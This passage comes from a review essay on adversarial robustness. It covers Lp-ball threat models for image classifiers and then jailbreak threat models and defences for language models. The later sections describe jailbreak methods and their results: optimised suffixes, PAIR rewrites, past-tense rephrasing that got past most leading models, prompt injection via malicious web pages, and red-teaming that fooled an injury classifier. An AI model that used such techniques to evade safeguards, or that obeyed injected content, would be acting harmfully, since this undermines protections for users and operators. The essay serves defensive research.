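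The computation required is another obstacle. Mangal and colleagues note that randomized smoothing needs so many runs per image that researchers typically test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. A company that used it would need that many runs for every input.

### What companies are known to do

There is little public evidence about companies, and most of it is old. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that organisations used more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This is roughly what they should do according to the break-even calculation. Both studies cover machine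 learning security in general, so neither shows how many companies use adversarial training against Lp changes.

Researchers who work on these defences report little use of them. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had both analysed the threats to a real system and used the standard rules to secure it. Kannan and colleagues warned the same year that their own defence was not enough to secure a real system. Five years later, Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were "not widely adopted" and that practitioners were willing to deploy models that adversarial examples could still fool. Companies may use such defences without announcing it, since describing a defence can help attackers, but no public example is well known.

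## The case for norm-bounded robustness as a research problem

Researchers can concede that few attackers stay inside the ball and still argue that it is worth studying. Goodfellow (2018) made this argument in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a security workshop lecture. He called norm balls a toy game and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. On this view, the game suits basic research because its rules are clear and it is hard to win, but it does not model real security problems, and one slide is titled "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball".

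### Copying labels from nearby images

Goodfellow's case for the ball starts with the problem of labelling images. Testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires the right answer for each one, and for photographs that usually means asking people. An attack produces new images for every defence it is run against, so labelling them all by hand would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow's solution is to copy the label of a test image to every image close enough to it. If the test image shows a frog, the nearby images are also labelled "frog", and a computer can score the classifier on any of them.

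The norm-ball threat model gives every image in the ball around a labelled photograph the same label as the photograph. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ radius of 8/255, each of the photograph's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so one label covers up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. That is still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images in this format.

When the ball is used to copy labels from original inputs to perturbed ones, it should be large. Goodfellow recommends making ε as large as possible without changing the class, and calls it a common misconception that changes should be small so that people can't see them. This case for norm balls relies on only one premise of the security argument, the one about true labels. Evidence that pixel norms match human vision poorly, or that attackers rarely need to hide, therefore doesn't count against it.

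It also gives a new reason to prefer L∞. Goodfellow compared the closest pairs of different MNIST digits with a digit that had random noise added, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s:

| Norm | Closest pair of different digits | Digit with noise of up to 0.3 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 63 | 784 |
| L1 | 19.9 | 116 |
| L2 | 2.83 | 4.8 |
| L∞ | 0.76 | 0.3 |

Under L0, L1 and L2, the noisy digit is further from its original than some images are from an image of a different digit. A ball large enough to include the noise would therefore also include images of a different class for some originals. Only L∞ puts the noisy digit closer, because it prevents the attacker from erasing or drawing a stroke by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels. Goodfellow meant this mainly as advice against L2, since L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

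However, 0.76 is only the distance to the nearest different digit in the dataset. It isn't a safe limit, because an image outside the dataset can be much closer. Tramèr and colleagues drew such images by hand within the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, and people gave 26% of them a new label. That budget is therefore too large by Goodfellow's standard.

### What a mistake inside the ball proves

Defenders also argue that robustness in the ball is a necessary part of a larger task. Borji, who wants researchers to work on the larger task instead, defines an adversarial example as any image that has the same true label as the original but gets a wrong answer. The change can be of any size, so rotation and blur count too. The argument then runs as follows:

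1. A classifier that succeeds at the larger task is right after every label-preserving change.
2. Every image in the ball is the result of a label-preserving change.
3. So a classifier that succeeds at the larger task is right everywhere in the ball.
4. So a classifier that makes even one mistake in the ball fails at the larger task.

The logic is valid, but the studies of changed labels found that step 2 is false for some images at the usual budgets. The benchmark therefore counts some correct answers as mistakes.

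The argument does not need step 2 if someone checks the altered images that the classifier got wrong. If an altered image still shows a horse and the classifier answers "dog", that is a real mistake, regardless of what else the ball contains. Raters for Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 1,902 of the attacked images misclassified by the team's best network still matched their labels. On that evidence, the network fails at the larger task on at least 19% of the test set. However, the check takes human labour, which label copying was meant to save.

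Carlini and colleagues write that a model which fails in the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. This assumes that realistic attackers can make the small changes the ball allows. Mangal and colleagues defend the ball but acknowledge an objection that, although it can give attackers too little power, it can also give them too much, because it assumes that they control the input completely. Attackers have that control when they upload an image file but not when they stand in front of a camera.

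A classifier can also withstand one kind of change while failing against perturbations inside the ball. The network trained on snow, for example, resisted most snow attacks but failed on every image under L∞ attacks. If an attacker could only add snow, failure inside the ball would be weak evidence that the attack would succeed. The claim is therefore most plausible for attackers who can edit pixels directly.

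Even where robustness within the ball is a necessary part of the larger task, working on it may not be a good way to make progress on the rest. For example, rounding the pixel values of MNIST digits raises accuracy under perturbations in the L∞ ball but does not help a network recognise a rotated digit.

### Three reasons to study robustness

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for evaluating a model's robustness, and only one of them is to stop attackers.

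Another reason to study norm-bounded robustness is to find rare failures. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests then have a chance of just under 0.1% of revealing the problem, so testers can't tell this system from one that never fails. An attack searches for failures deliberately and may find one quickly. If a powerful attack finds nothing, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will make the system misbehave. For an Lp attack, this inference covers only randomness that stays within the ball, such as faint sensor noise, and not fog or a fallen stop sign.

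The remaining reason to study norm-bounded robustness is to compare machines with people. Classifiers match people on many ordinary test sets, yet small changes that hardly affect people can reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance level. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. This comparison makes sense even if nobody is trying to hide a change to the input. It does require a human score, however, and the CIFAR-10 estimate by Bartoldson's group used only three raters.

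Mangal and colleagues develop a similar idea with a thought experiment about two classifiers. Both label a picture of a dog correctly, but one does so because the picture contains a tennis ball, and it therefore labels a cat with a tennis ball as a dog. Mangal and colleagues call a model conceptually sound if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for the answer. If a meaningless pattern of pixel changes alters the answer, the model is relying on something else. One such pattern is enough to show this, whether or not real attackers would use it.

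Researchers should design a study to fit its purpose. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence for a particular spam filter, whose attackers can't see the model, needs a very different evaluation from a car's vision system that is being tested for worst-case robustness.

### Rules precise enough to refute a defence

The clearest success of the Lp-norm ball is that it made false claims of robustness easy to expose. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had together shown by July 2018 that 18 published defences were less robust than reported.

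A norm bound makes it easy to tell whether an attack refutes a claim of robustness. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with a smaller change refutes the claim. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack with L∞ changes of 0.1 would not, because the claim doesn't cover them. They still consider such a result useful, since it shows that the defence may be of limited practical value. If the rule were instead that the picture must keep its content, attackers and defenders could argue over whether each altered image met it.

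Failed attacks within a fixed norm bound can also support a claim that a defence is robust. Gilmer and colleagues report that many researchers had tried to break Mądry's MNIST defence within its L∞ limit and that none had succeeded by mid-2018.

Precise rules also let readers spot some faulty evaluations without running an attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, where a defence appears more robust against a stronger attacker. For example, an attacker who may cause any wrong label can always copy one who must cause a particular wrong label, so the first should succeed at least as often. If a paper reports the opposite, its attacks probably missed some adversarial examples.

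Refuting a defence takes skill. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a series of published defences. The researchers read each paper for possible weaknesses, designed a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, ran the attack, and revised it based on what they learned. They recorded the steps they actually took so that others could learn the method. They also cautioned that a faulty evaluation doesn't prove the underlying technique worthless.

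Gilmer and colleagues concluded from the 18 failures that because researchers can only estimate robust accuracy by attacking a model, they publish figures that later work overturns. Gilmer and colleagues did not expect a complete solution to this problem. Goodfellow argued that broken defences are nevertheless often useful, because they lead researchers to develop the stronger attacks that expose them.

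The cycle of claims and refutations wasted effort, but researchers learned from it to test a defence against attacks designed for it, a lesson that applies to any threat model.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 45.8% for Mądry's network in 2017 to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network in 2024. The true gain is probably a little larger, because the 2024 network was tested with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attacks available in 2017. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.3% to 93.68%, so the gain in robustness did not come from giving up more clean accuracy.

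That network still led the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. The top entry in Bunzel's list, at 75.28%, is the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse. An attack adapted to that operation cut the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original's, so the original's record has stood since 2024.

Progress has required a lot of computation. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one. The 2024 network was trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the originals, which took more than 10²¹ operations. Some of the gain came from using computation more efficiently. With the same amount of training computation as the previous record holder, Bartoldson's group trained a network with less than a third as many parameters and reached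 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. Their formulas predict that accuracy will level off at about 90%.

Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100, a slightly harder dataset. The best result on the RobustBench leaderboard at the same budget is 42.66%, from a network published in 2023. MeanSparse again scored higher under AutoAttack, at 44.78%, but its accuracy fell to 42.25% under an adapted attack.

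CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has served well as a problem on which researchers can measure progress, but it is less clear whether it has led to new ideas. Borji observed in 2022 that the most effective defence was still adversarial training, which had been proposed by the people who first popularised the problem.

### By-products of the research

Work on the ball has also produced methods and findings that are useful for other purposes.

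The Lp-norm ball gives researchers a fixed mathematical set over which to prove theorems about neural networks. Mangal and colleagues argue that using a second network to judge similarity instead would make a proof unreliable, because an attacker could fool both networks at once.

If a classifier is correct and certified on some share of ordinary images, its accuracy provably can't fall below that share, however an attacker changes images within the budget. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share measured on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of the true share with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee assumes that the true label stays the same throughout each ball, so it is limited by the evidence that labels can change within a ball.

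Only some certification methods have moved from toy datasets to ImageNet. Proving the robustness of a network that has already been trained takes up to five minutes per image, and even then the best tools reach an answer on at most 80% of images for a small network. Mangal and colleagues therefore favour training networks to be easy to certify.

Researchers often adapt a network trained on one collection of photographs to another task. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which robust networks were a better starting point for this than ordinary ones. Goodfellow gives virtual adversarial training as another example of robustness helping networks learn. This method trains a network to give the same answer before and after an image changes slightly. The image needs no label, because the method compares the two answers with each other. The method performed best in a 2018 comparison of methods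 that learn from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images.

An image gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the score of a class. It usually looks like noise in ordinary networks, but in robust ones it tends to follow shapes that people can recognise. Consistent with this, Gaziv and colleagues found that image changes made with a robust network swayed people's answers, while equally large changes made with an ordinary network hardly did.

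*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. The shared features interfere slightly with one another, and an attacker can combine many small interferences to change the network's answer. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. The networks without adversarial training had about twice as much interference between features as the robust ones.

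They then used sparse autoencoders to examine an ordinary version of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and versions trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a network's internal values from a few features at a time, and their reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks. The evidence is indirect because nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network. If the explanation is right, it could also account for some of the lost clean accuracy, since a network can store fewer features when they share fewer neurons.

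Neuroscientists use a network's internal values to predict activity in the brain's visual areas. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compared 14 existing networks with several adversarially trained ones. It used scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures. The adversarially trained networks predicted the scans about as well as the ordinary ones.

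McNeal and Ratan Murty altered the pictures by an L2 distance of 5, which people in a pilot test could not notice. Predictions based on ordinary networks shifted sharply, while those based on robust networks were much more stable. Shifting the robust predictions as far took larger changes to the pictures, and these changes made sense to people. For example, to raise the predicted response of the face area, the attack made a picture look more like a face. Such changes also affected the predictions of other models, especially other robust ones.

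McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks are the better models of the brain, but their study provides predictions to test more than it demonstrates a closer match. Adversarial training aims for stability under small changes, and nobody has yet scanned people while they look at the altered pictures.

### Optimising the measure itself

Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve the toy problem and do well both on images that researchers can score by copying labels and on images they can't. In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called the outcome disappointing. The best defences, whether tested empirically or certified, came from optimising the measure directly and did not generalise outside the ball.

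Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, reply to the argument for the ball as a research problem mainly by questioning its value as a proxy. A proxy is useful if improving it improves the thing it stands for. Adversarial training uses the benchmark's own attack, so a higher score may show only that the network was trained for the test. They compare adversarial examples in general with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The same law could apply to robust accuracy.

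They also suggest that the problem stayed popular because measurable rules make follow-up research easy. An apparently anonymous forum summary of their paper, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, says more bluntly that such attacks fit in one short equation, need no specialist knowledge, and are fun to read about because a tiny change has such an absurd effect. Studying real spam or phishing, by contrast, takes data and contacts that most researchers don't have. Mangal and colleagues cite a conservative estimate of more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness by 2024.

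Because norm-bounded robustness is easy to state, the number of papers on it is no evidence of its importance, but it can still be a good research problem. Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers present work on small changes to inputs as a contribution to machine learning, not to security. In a separate note, Goodfellow says such work can be useful basic research and may later have implications for security.

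The best argument for norm-bounded research is that its methods have transferred to other kinds of perturbation better than its trained networks have. A network trained in an L∞ ball gains little protection from rotations, but training on the worst of several rotations works well, and that approach comes from the same min-max problem. Mangal and colleagues similarly point to researchers who certify robustness to rotation by putting a norm ball around the angle instead of the pixels. Not every method transfers, however. Gradient search works in a norm ball around the pixels but performed badly on rotations.

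### Evidence for and against the proxy

Gilmer and colleagues propose a test that could help settle the dispute. Researchers would collect families of label-preserving changes, such as drawing lines across a digit or altering its background, and keep some of them out of training. If networks with higher robust accuracy also did better on the held-out families, the ball would be a good proxy. The comparison would have to include clean accuracy, because a network that is better at recognising objects in general may improve on both measures.

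The evidence for this proxy is mixed. In tests by Kang and colleagues, L∞ training at a small budget greatly improved robustness to unforeseen attacks, but a larger budget reduced it while still raising L∞ robustness. Robustness within the ball may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a network is robust at all, but a poor guide to which of two robust networks is better.

A network could pass a test with random held-out changes and still be easy to fool, because random changes usually do less harm than changes chosen by an attack. Researchers would also optimise for any published set of held-out changes, so they would have to keep replacing it.

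Goodfellow's hope suggests a more demanding goal, a defence that does well both inside and outside the ball without ever training on attacks. In 2018 he knew of only a few such indirect methods, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of each answer. Success with such a method would be strong evidence that the toy problem can lead to a general solution. If scores keep rising for years only because defences train on the benchmark's own attack, the fruit fly comparison will look less apt.

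## Choosing threat models for language models and AI safety research

Many plans for making AI safe need a model that behaves well on every input an opponent could find, not just on most inputs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this worst-case robustness may keep lagging behind average performance as models improve. It pointed to AlphaZero-style game-playing systems, which are superhuman but still highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

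In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gave alignment researchers a similar warning, advising them to avoid any research problem that contains adversarial examples as a special case. An example would be a plan that needs an image model to be right about every possible picture. Some 9,000 papers on adversarial examples had made very limited progress on that one small problem. Carlini then broke a defence from that year's leading computer security conference. The attack in the defence's own evaluation code had raised the model's accuracy, when an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character to make the attack search in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

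### Why a jailbreak has no natural ball

A language model reads a prompt and writes a reply, both made of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway.

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) why jailbreaks have nothing like the Lp ball. The 2026 conference version is titled *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. With images, the right answer depends on the input, so the threat model has to keep the attacker close to the original. Instructions for building a bomb are a bad answer to any prompt, so the attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original prompt. The attacker usually writes the whole prompt, which in Gilmer's taxonomy is a free choice of starting point.

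Text also lacks a good distance measure for defining small changes. Adding "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning and share few words with the original.

Without the ball, researchers can no longer score an attack by copying the original input's label, so someone has to decide whether the reply is harmful. Early studies searched replies for standard refusal phrases, and most now use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it contains nothing harmful. A defence that filters replies with something similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score while missing whatever the judge misses.

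Attacks are also harder to find. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so gradients are a poor guide. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that this removes a useful check. An attacker with an unlimited pixel budget can always fool an image classifier, so if such an attack fails, the evaluation must be faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the prompt and no added defence, and people writing prompts by hand did better. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. Carlini said in the talk that two days were enough to check an image defence, and that probably nobody knew how to do the same for a language model.

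Current threat models limit the attacker's access to the model instead of the size of the change to an input. *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreaks, assumes an attacker who wants to get harmful content with little effort, using prompts that work across many tasks and models. A black-box attacker sees only the model's replies, while a white-box attacker sees all its internal values. Both can submit any prompt, but neither may retrain the model or write the start of its reply.

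### Pixel budgets for models that also read images

Many language models now accept pictures, and the L∞ ball applies to these unchanged. It gives an attacker far more inputs to choose from than a short piece of text does. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has up to 17¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸, or about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰, versions in which no colour value changes by more than 8/255. Gradient search also works on pixels, so pictures are a convenient way to show that a model's refusals can fail.

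The perturbation budget no longer serves its main purpose, though, because a harmful reply is wrong whatever the picture shows. Someone who wants such a reply can upload any picture. An attack's success rate inside the ball is therefore only a lower bound on what that person could achieve, and a defence that works inside the ball may fail on a picture made from scratch.

### Balls around word embeddings

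Norm balls have found a second use inside language models, as a way to train them. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding, and embeddings can change by small amounts even though tokens can't. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put an L2 ball around the embedding of every token in the prompt:

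$$T(x) = \{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \text{ for every token } i\}$$

The model's input is the embedding of each token *i* plus a perturbation δᵢ. The budget ε, which limits the size of δᵢ, was between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. At each step, the attack finds perturbations that make a harmful reply most likely, and training then makes that reply less likely and a refusal more likely. Almost none of the points in these balls correspond to text that someone could type, so the ball is a training device here and no longer describes an attacker.

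Adversarial training is faster with embedding attacks than with suffixes made of real tokens. R2D2, an earlier method that trained on such suffixes, needed 2,565 forward passes through the model to find each one. An embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes. One training update took 3.2 seconds with embedding attacks, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

Xhonneux and colleagues then tested the models with attacks that are not limited by a norm. In one of these, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the whole prompt to find a version that works. The test used only 40 harmful requests. PAIR succeeded on 16 of them (40%) against a model trained with R2D2 and on 4 (10%) against a model of the same family trained with embedding balls. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without the embedding attacks did not make it more robust, which suggests that training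 against those attacks produced the robustness.

The gain was uneven, as PAIR still often succeeded against two other models trained with the same method. Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that their models, like the R2D2 model, tended to refuse requests phrased as commands, as the training examples were, and to accept the same requests phrased politely, whether they were harmful or harmless. The models had partly learned to recognise a style of sentence, much as Mądry's MNIST network had learned to threshold pixels.

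Two theoretical results bear on why training on impossible inputs should help against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified model and derives a bound on its error under attacks on the original input. The bound shrinks as the radius of the embedding balls used in training grows. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result that training on suffixes of one length protects against suffixes on the order of that length squared. Both results concern particular kinds of attack, and neither would explain robustness to a polite rewording.

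### Balls around internal activations

The same idea can be applied deeper in the network, to the activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Later layers tend to represent more abstract features. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let the attack change the prompt's activations at four layers, with a separate L2 limit at each. They hoped that these changes would stand in for many different prompts that cause the same bad behaviour.

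The limits were chosen by trial and error. A later experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, kept the L2 norm of perturbations below 6.0 at the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24. Such limits have no meaning to a person, but they don't need one because the model is tested afterwards with real prompts.

For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from 2024, these are the shares of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded:

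| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and activation balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites the whole prompt) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Optimised suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many examples of compliance plus a suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The robustness carried over to these attacks, even though none of them has a norm limit. The score on a broad test of knowledge fell only slightly as a result, from 63.8% to 61.3%. Ordinary refusal training made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, which a test with suffixes alone would have missed. The last column combines both kinds of ball, so the table doesn't show their separate effects.

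Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the model by hand. They found this relatively difficult, but some prompts worked, so the low rates in the table apply only to the attacks tested and are not worst-case rates. The rates also depend on the grader. From manual checks, they estimated that in some cases most of the replies the grader marked as successful attacks may have been false alarms, which would make the true rates lower.

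Later work applies the same method to different targets. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed for activation attacks, but tests them on language models used as classifiers and leaves free-form replies to future work. Classification has a fixed set of right answers, which makes these tests easy to score, as it did for image experiments.

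### Limits on the number of added tokens

Counting added tokens is the closest thing in text to an L0 budget, and it allows a proof. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an attacker who starts from a harmful prompt *P* and appends a suffix α of at most *d* tokens:

$$\{P + \alpha : |\alpha| \le d\}$$

Their defence needs a safety filter, a model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. It then works as follows:

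1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone.
3. Call the prompt harmful if the filter objected to any of these versions.

If the attacker added *d* tokens or fewer, one of the versions is *P* itself. So if the filter classifies *P* as harmful, no suffix within the limit can hide it. This holds however the filter works, and 21 runs cover all 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens.

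The certified accuracy is the filter's accuracy on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked. This was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller model trained for the task. A filter that flagged every prompt would also score 100%, so Kumar and colleagues tested harmless prompts too. With up to 20 tokens erased, the Llama 2 filter let through 97% of them and the smaller model 98%. They didn't certify harmless prompts against attack, because nobody has a reason to make an innocent request look harmful. A guarantee that covers only one class usually isn't enough for an image classifier.

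The number of checks rises steeply if the attacker may put the tokens elsewhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens and *d* = 20, defending against a single block inserted anywhere takes about 2,000 checks. If the tokens may be scattered, there are more than 10²⁰ sets of tokens to erase and check.

The certificate gives no guarantee against an attacker with no limit. Rewording the request changes *P*, and the proof then applies only if the filter classifies the new wording as harmful. The attacker can also split a harmful request into several innocent questions. Like 8/255, the limit applies to one known method of attack. Kumar and colleagues chose it because published attacks at the time added suffixes, and they agree that a malicious user has no reason to keep a change small or hidden.

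### A worst-case task without a ball

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to do without any such limit. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to study systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. They chose physical injury in fiction as their example of a failure because it was harmless to study and easy for people to recognise. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and a classifier must reject every fourth sentence that introduces an injury to a character.

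Attackers could write any story they liked, so people had to label each example. Researchers who use an Lp ball avoid this work by giving every point in the ball the original example's label. The team started with labelled snippets from fan fiction and then trained on three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier accepted, a language model paraphrased these passages, and contractors then used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

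Robust accuracy is undefined without a fixed set of allowed changes, so Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to find a failure. Adversarial training raised the average from 13 to 26 minutes when contractors had a tool to help them search, and from 20 to 44 minutes when they didn't. The classifiers each missed two or three of 2,447 injurious snippets from ordinary data, with or without adversarial training.

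The time measure works for any kind of attack, and it relates to attackers' real costs, which Apruzzese and colleagues found that research papers almost never report. But the result depends on who searches for failures. Members of the research team found worse failures than the contractors did, partly because the two groups searched differently.

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged failures that the figures had not captured. In about 40 minutes, a researcher had used the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to accept the passage. Training on the contractors' examples had not removed such obvious failures. Those examples were mostly borderline cases, such as a hint that somebody had died earlier, because the contractors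 had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, which led them to the boundary of the definition.

Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the particular methods used to attack it in training. Defences trained in an Lp ball have the same weakness. Removing the ball did not fix it, because the training attacks were still a narrow sample of the possible attacks.

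The ordinary test data couldn't have shown much improvement either. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Even a classifier with no misses could have had a true miss rate of 0.12%, which is far too high for a system that makes millions of decisions and must never fail.

Redwood regretted the positive tone of its first announcement, but did not think the project showed that adversarial training fails, because the models were small and the team had rarely updated them. It also came to see the task as flawed. A classifier could miss an injury simply because it didn't understand the passage, and using a larger model would fix many such mistakes without teaching researchers anything about alignment. The disasters that worry safety researchers most, such as a model breaking into the computers it runs on, require a capable model, so Redwood wanted future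 tasks in which only a capable model can fail.

### Realistic attackers and measurable problems

Safety researchers have drawn two seemingly conflicting lessons from the Lp ball. One is that threat models should be broader. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) recommends studying attacks that people can see, attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance, and attackers who can only query a system. Its examples include malware and the evasion of copyright detectors. It also recommends that defenders use methods the standard threat model leaves out, such as comparing the views from a car's several cameras.

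They say simplified problems help to drive progress, but they advise against "focusing too heavily on any one particular simplification".

Four years later, Rando and colleagues worried about the opposite problem. By then most papers on language models placed no limits on the attacker, and nobody could say with confidence whether a defence worked. They recommend that a paper state whether it aims to find real vulnerabilities or to advance scientific understanding. For the first aim, showing that a deployed model can produce clearly dangerous content is useful even without an exact definition of "harmful". For the second, they want formal sub-problems that serve the same purpose as the Lp ball did for images.

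Schwinn and colleagues reached a similar view independently. They blame the wasted decade on careless evaluation and the pursuit of benchmark scores more than on the Lp ball. They propose narrow tests, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect more reliably than harm in general. They also want public leaderboards, and they want more work on open models because companies change their proprietary models without notice. They intend these proposals to complement research on realistic attacks.

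The two lessons conflict less than they seem to, because the field changed between the 2021 paper and the one by Rando's group, both of which Carlini worked on. In 2021 most researchers were studying one precise problem that few attackers cared about. By 2025 many were studying a realistic problem that they couldn't measure.

Researchers still disagree about how worrying the failure on images is. Rando and colleagues argue that if researchers can't make progress on well-defined, limited problems, they have little hope of making progress on vaguer ones. This holds only if the limited problem is easier, and in some ways it isn't. Someone defending an image model has to get the right answer on every input, using a single fixed model that the attacker knows everything about. A company that runs a chat model can refuse doubtful requests, filter both prompts and replies, and watch for users who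 make repeated attempts. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that such filters have had strong results against harmful requests, whereas detectors of small pixel changes mostly failed. Rando and colleagues reply that layers of secret defences make rigorous testing impossible, and that preventing most attacks is different from withstanding the worst one.

Neither paper seems to have received a direct published reply in 2026, but both habits continued in that year's research. *SoK* lets the attacker write any prompt, while the work on embeddings and activations trains models on precisely defined balls and then tests them with unlimited prompts.

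A more promising way to get precise rules is to specify the outcome that counts as success and allow any input. The Lp ball made success easy to check by restricting what the attacker could submit, but some outcomes are easy to check for any input. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger. The attacker may type anything, and a program can check whether the model revealed the key. Since a working input exists, an attack that fails must have searched poorly. After the injury project, Redwood likewise moved to simple tasks that a program could check, with no restriction on inputs. Some attacks on AI agents also have easily checked outcomes, without a specially trained model. If a malicious web page is designed to make an agent send an email, a program can check whether the agent sent it.

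Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who concentrate on such simplified tasks may miss the attacks that matter. In their example, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past the safeguards of most leading models of the time. People found this by experimenting on real systems, and no automated attack had revealed it.
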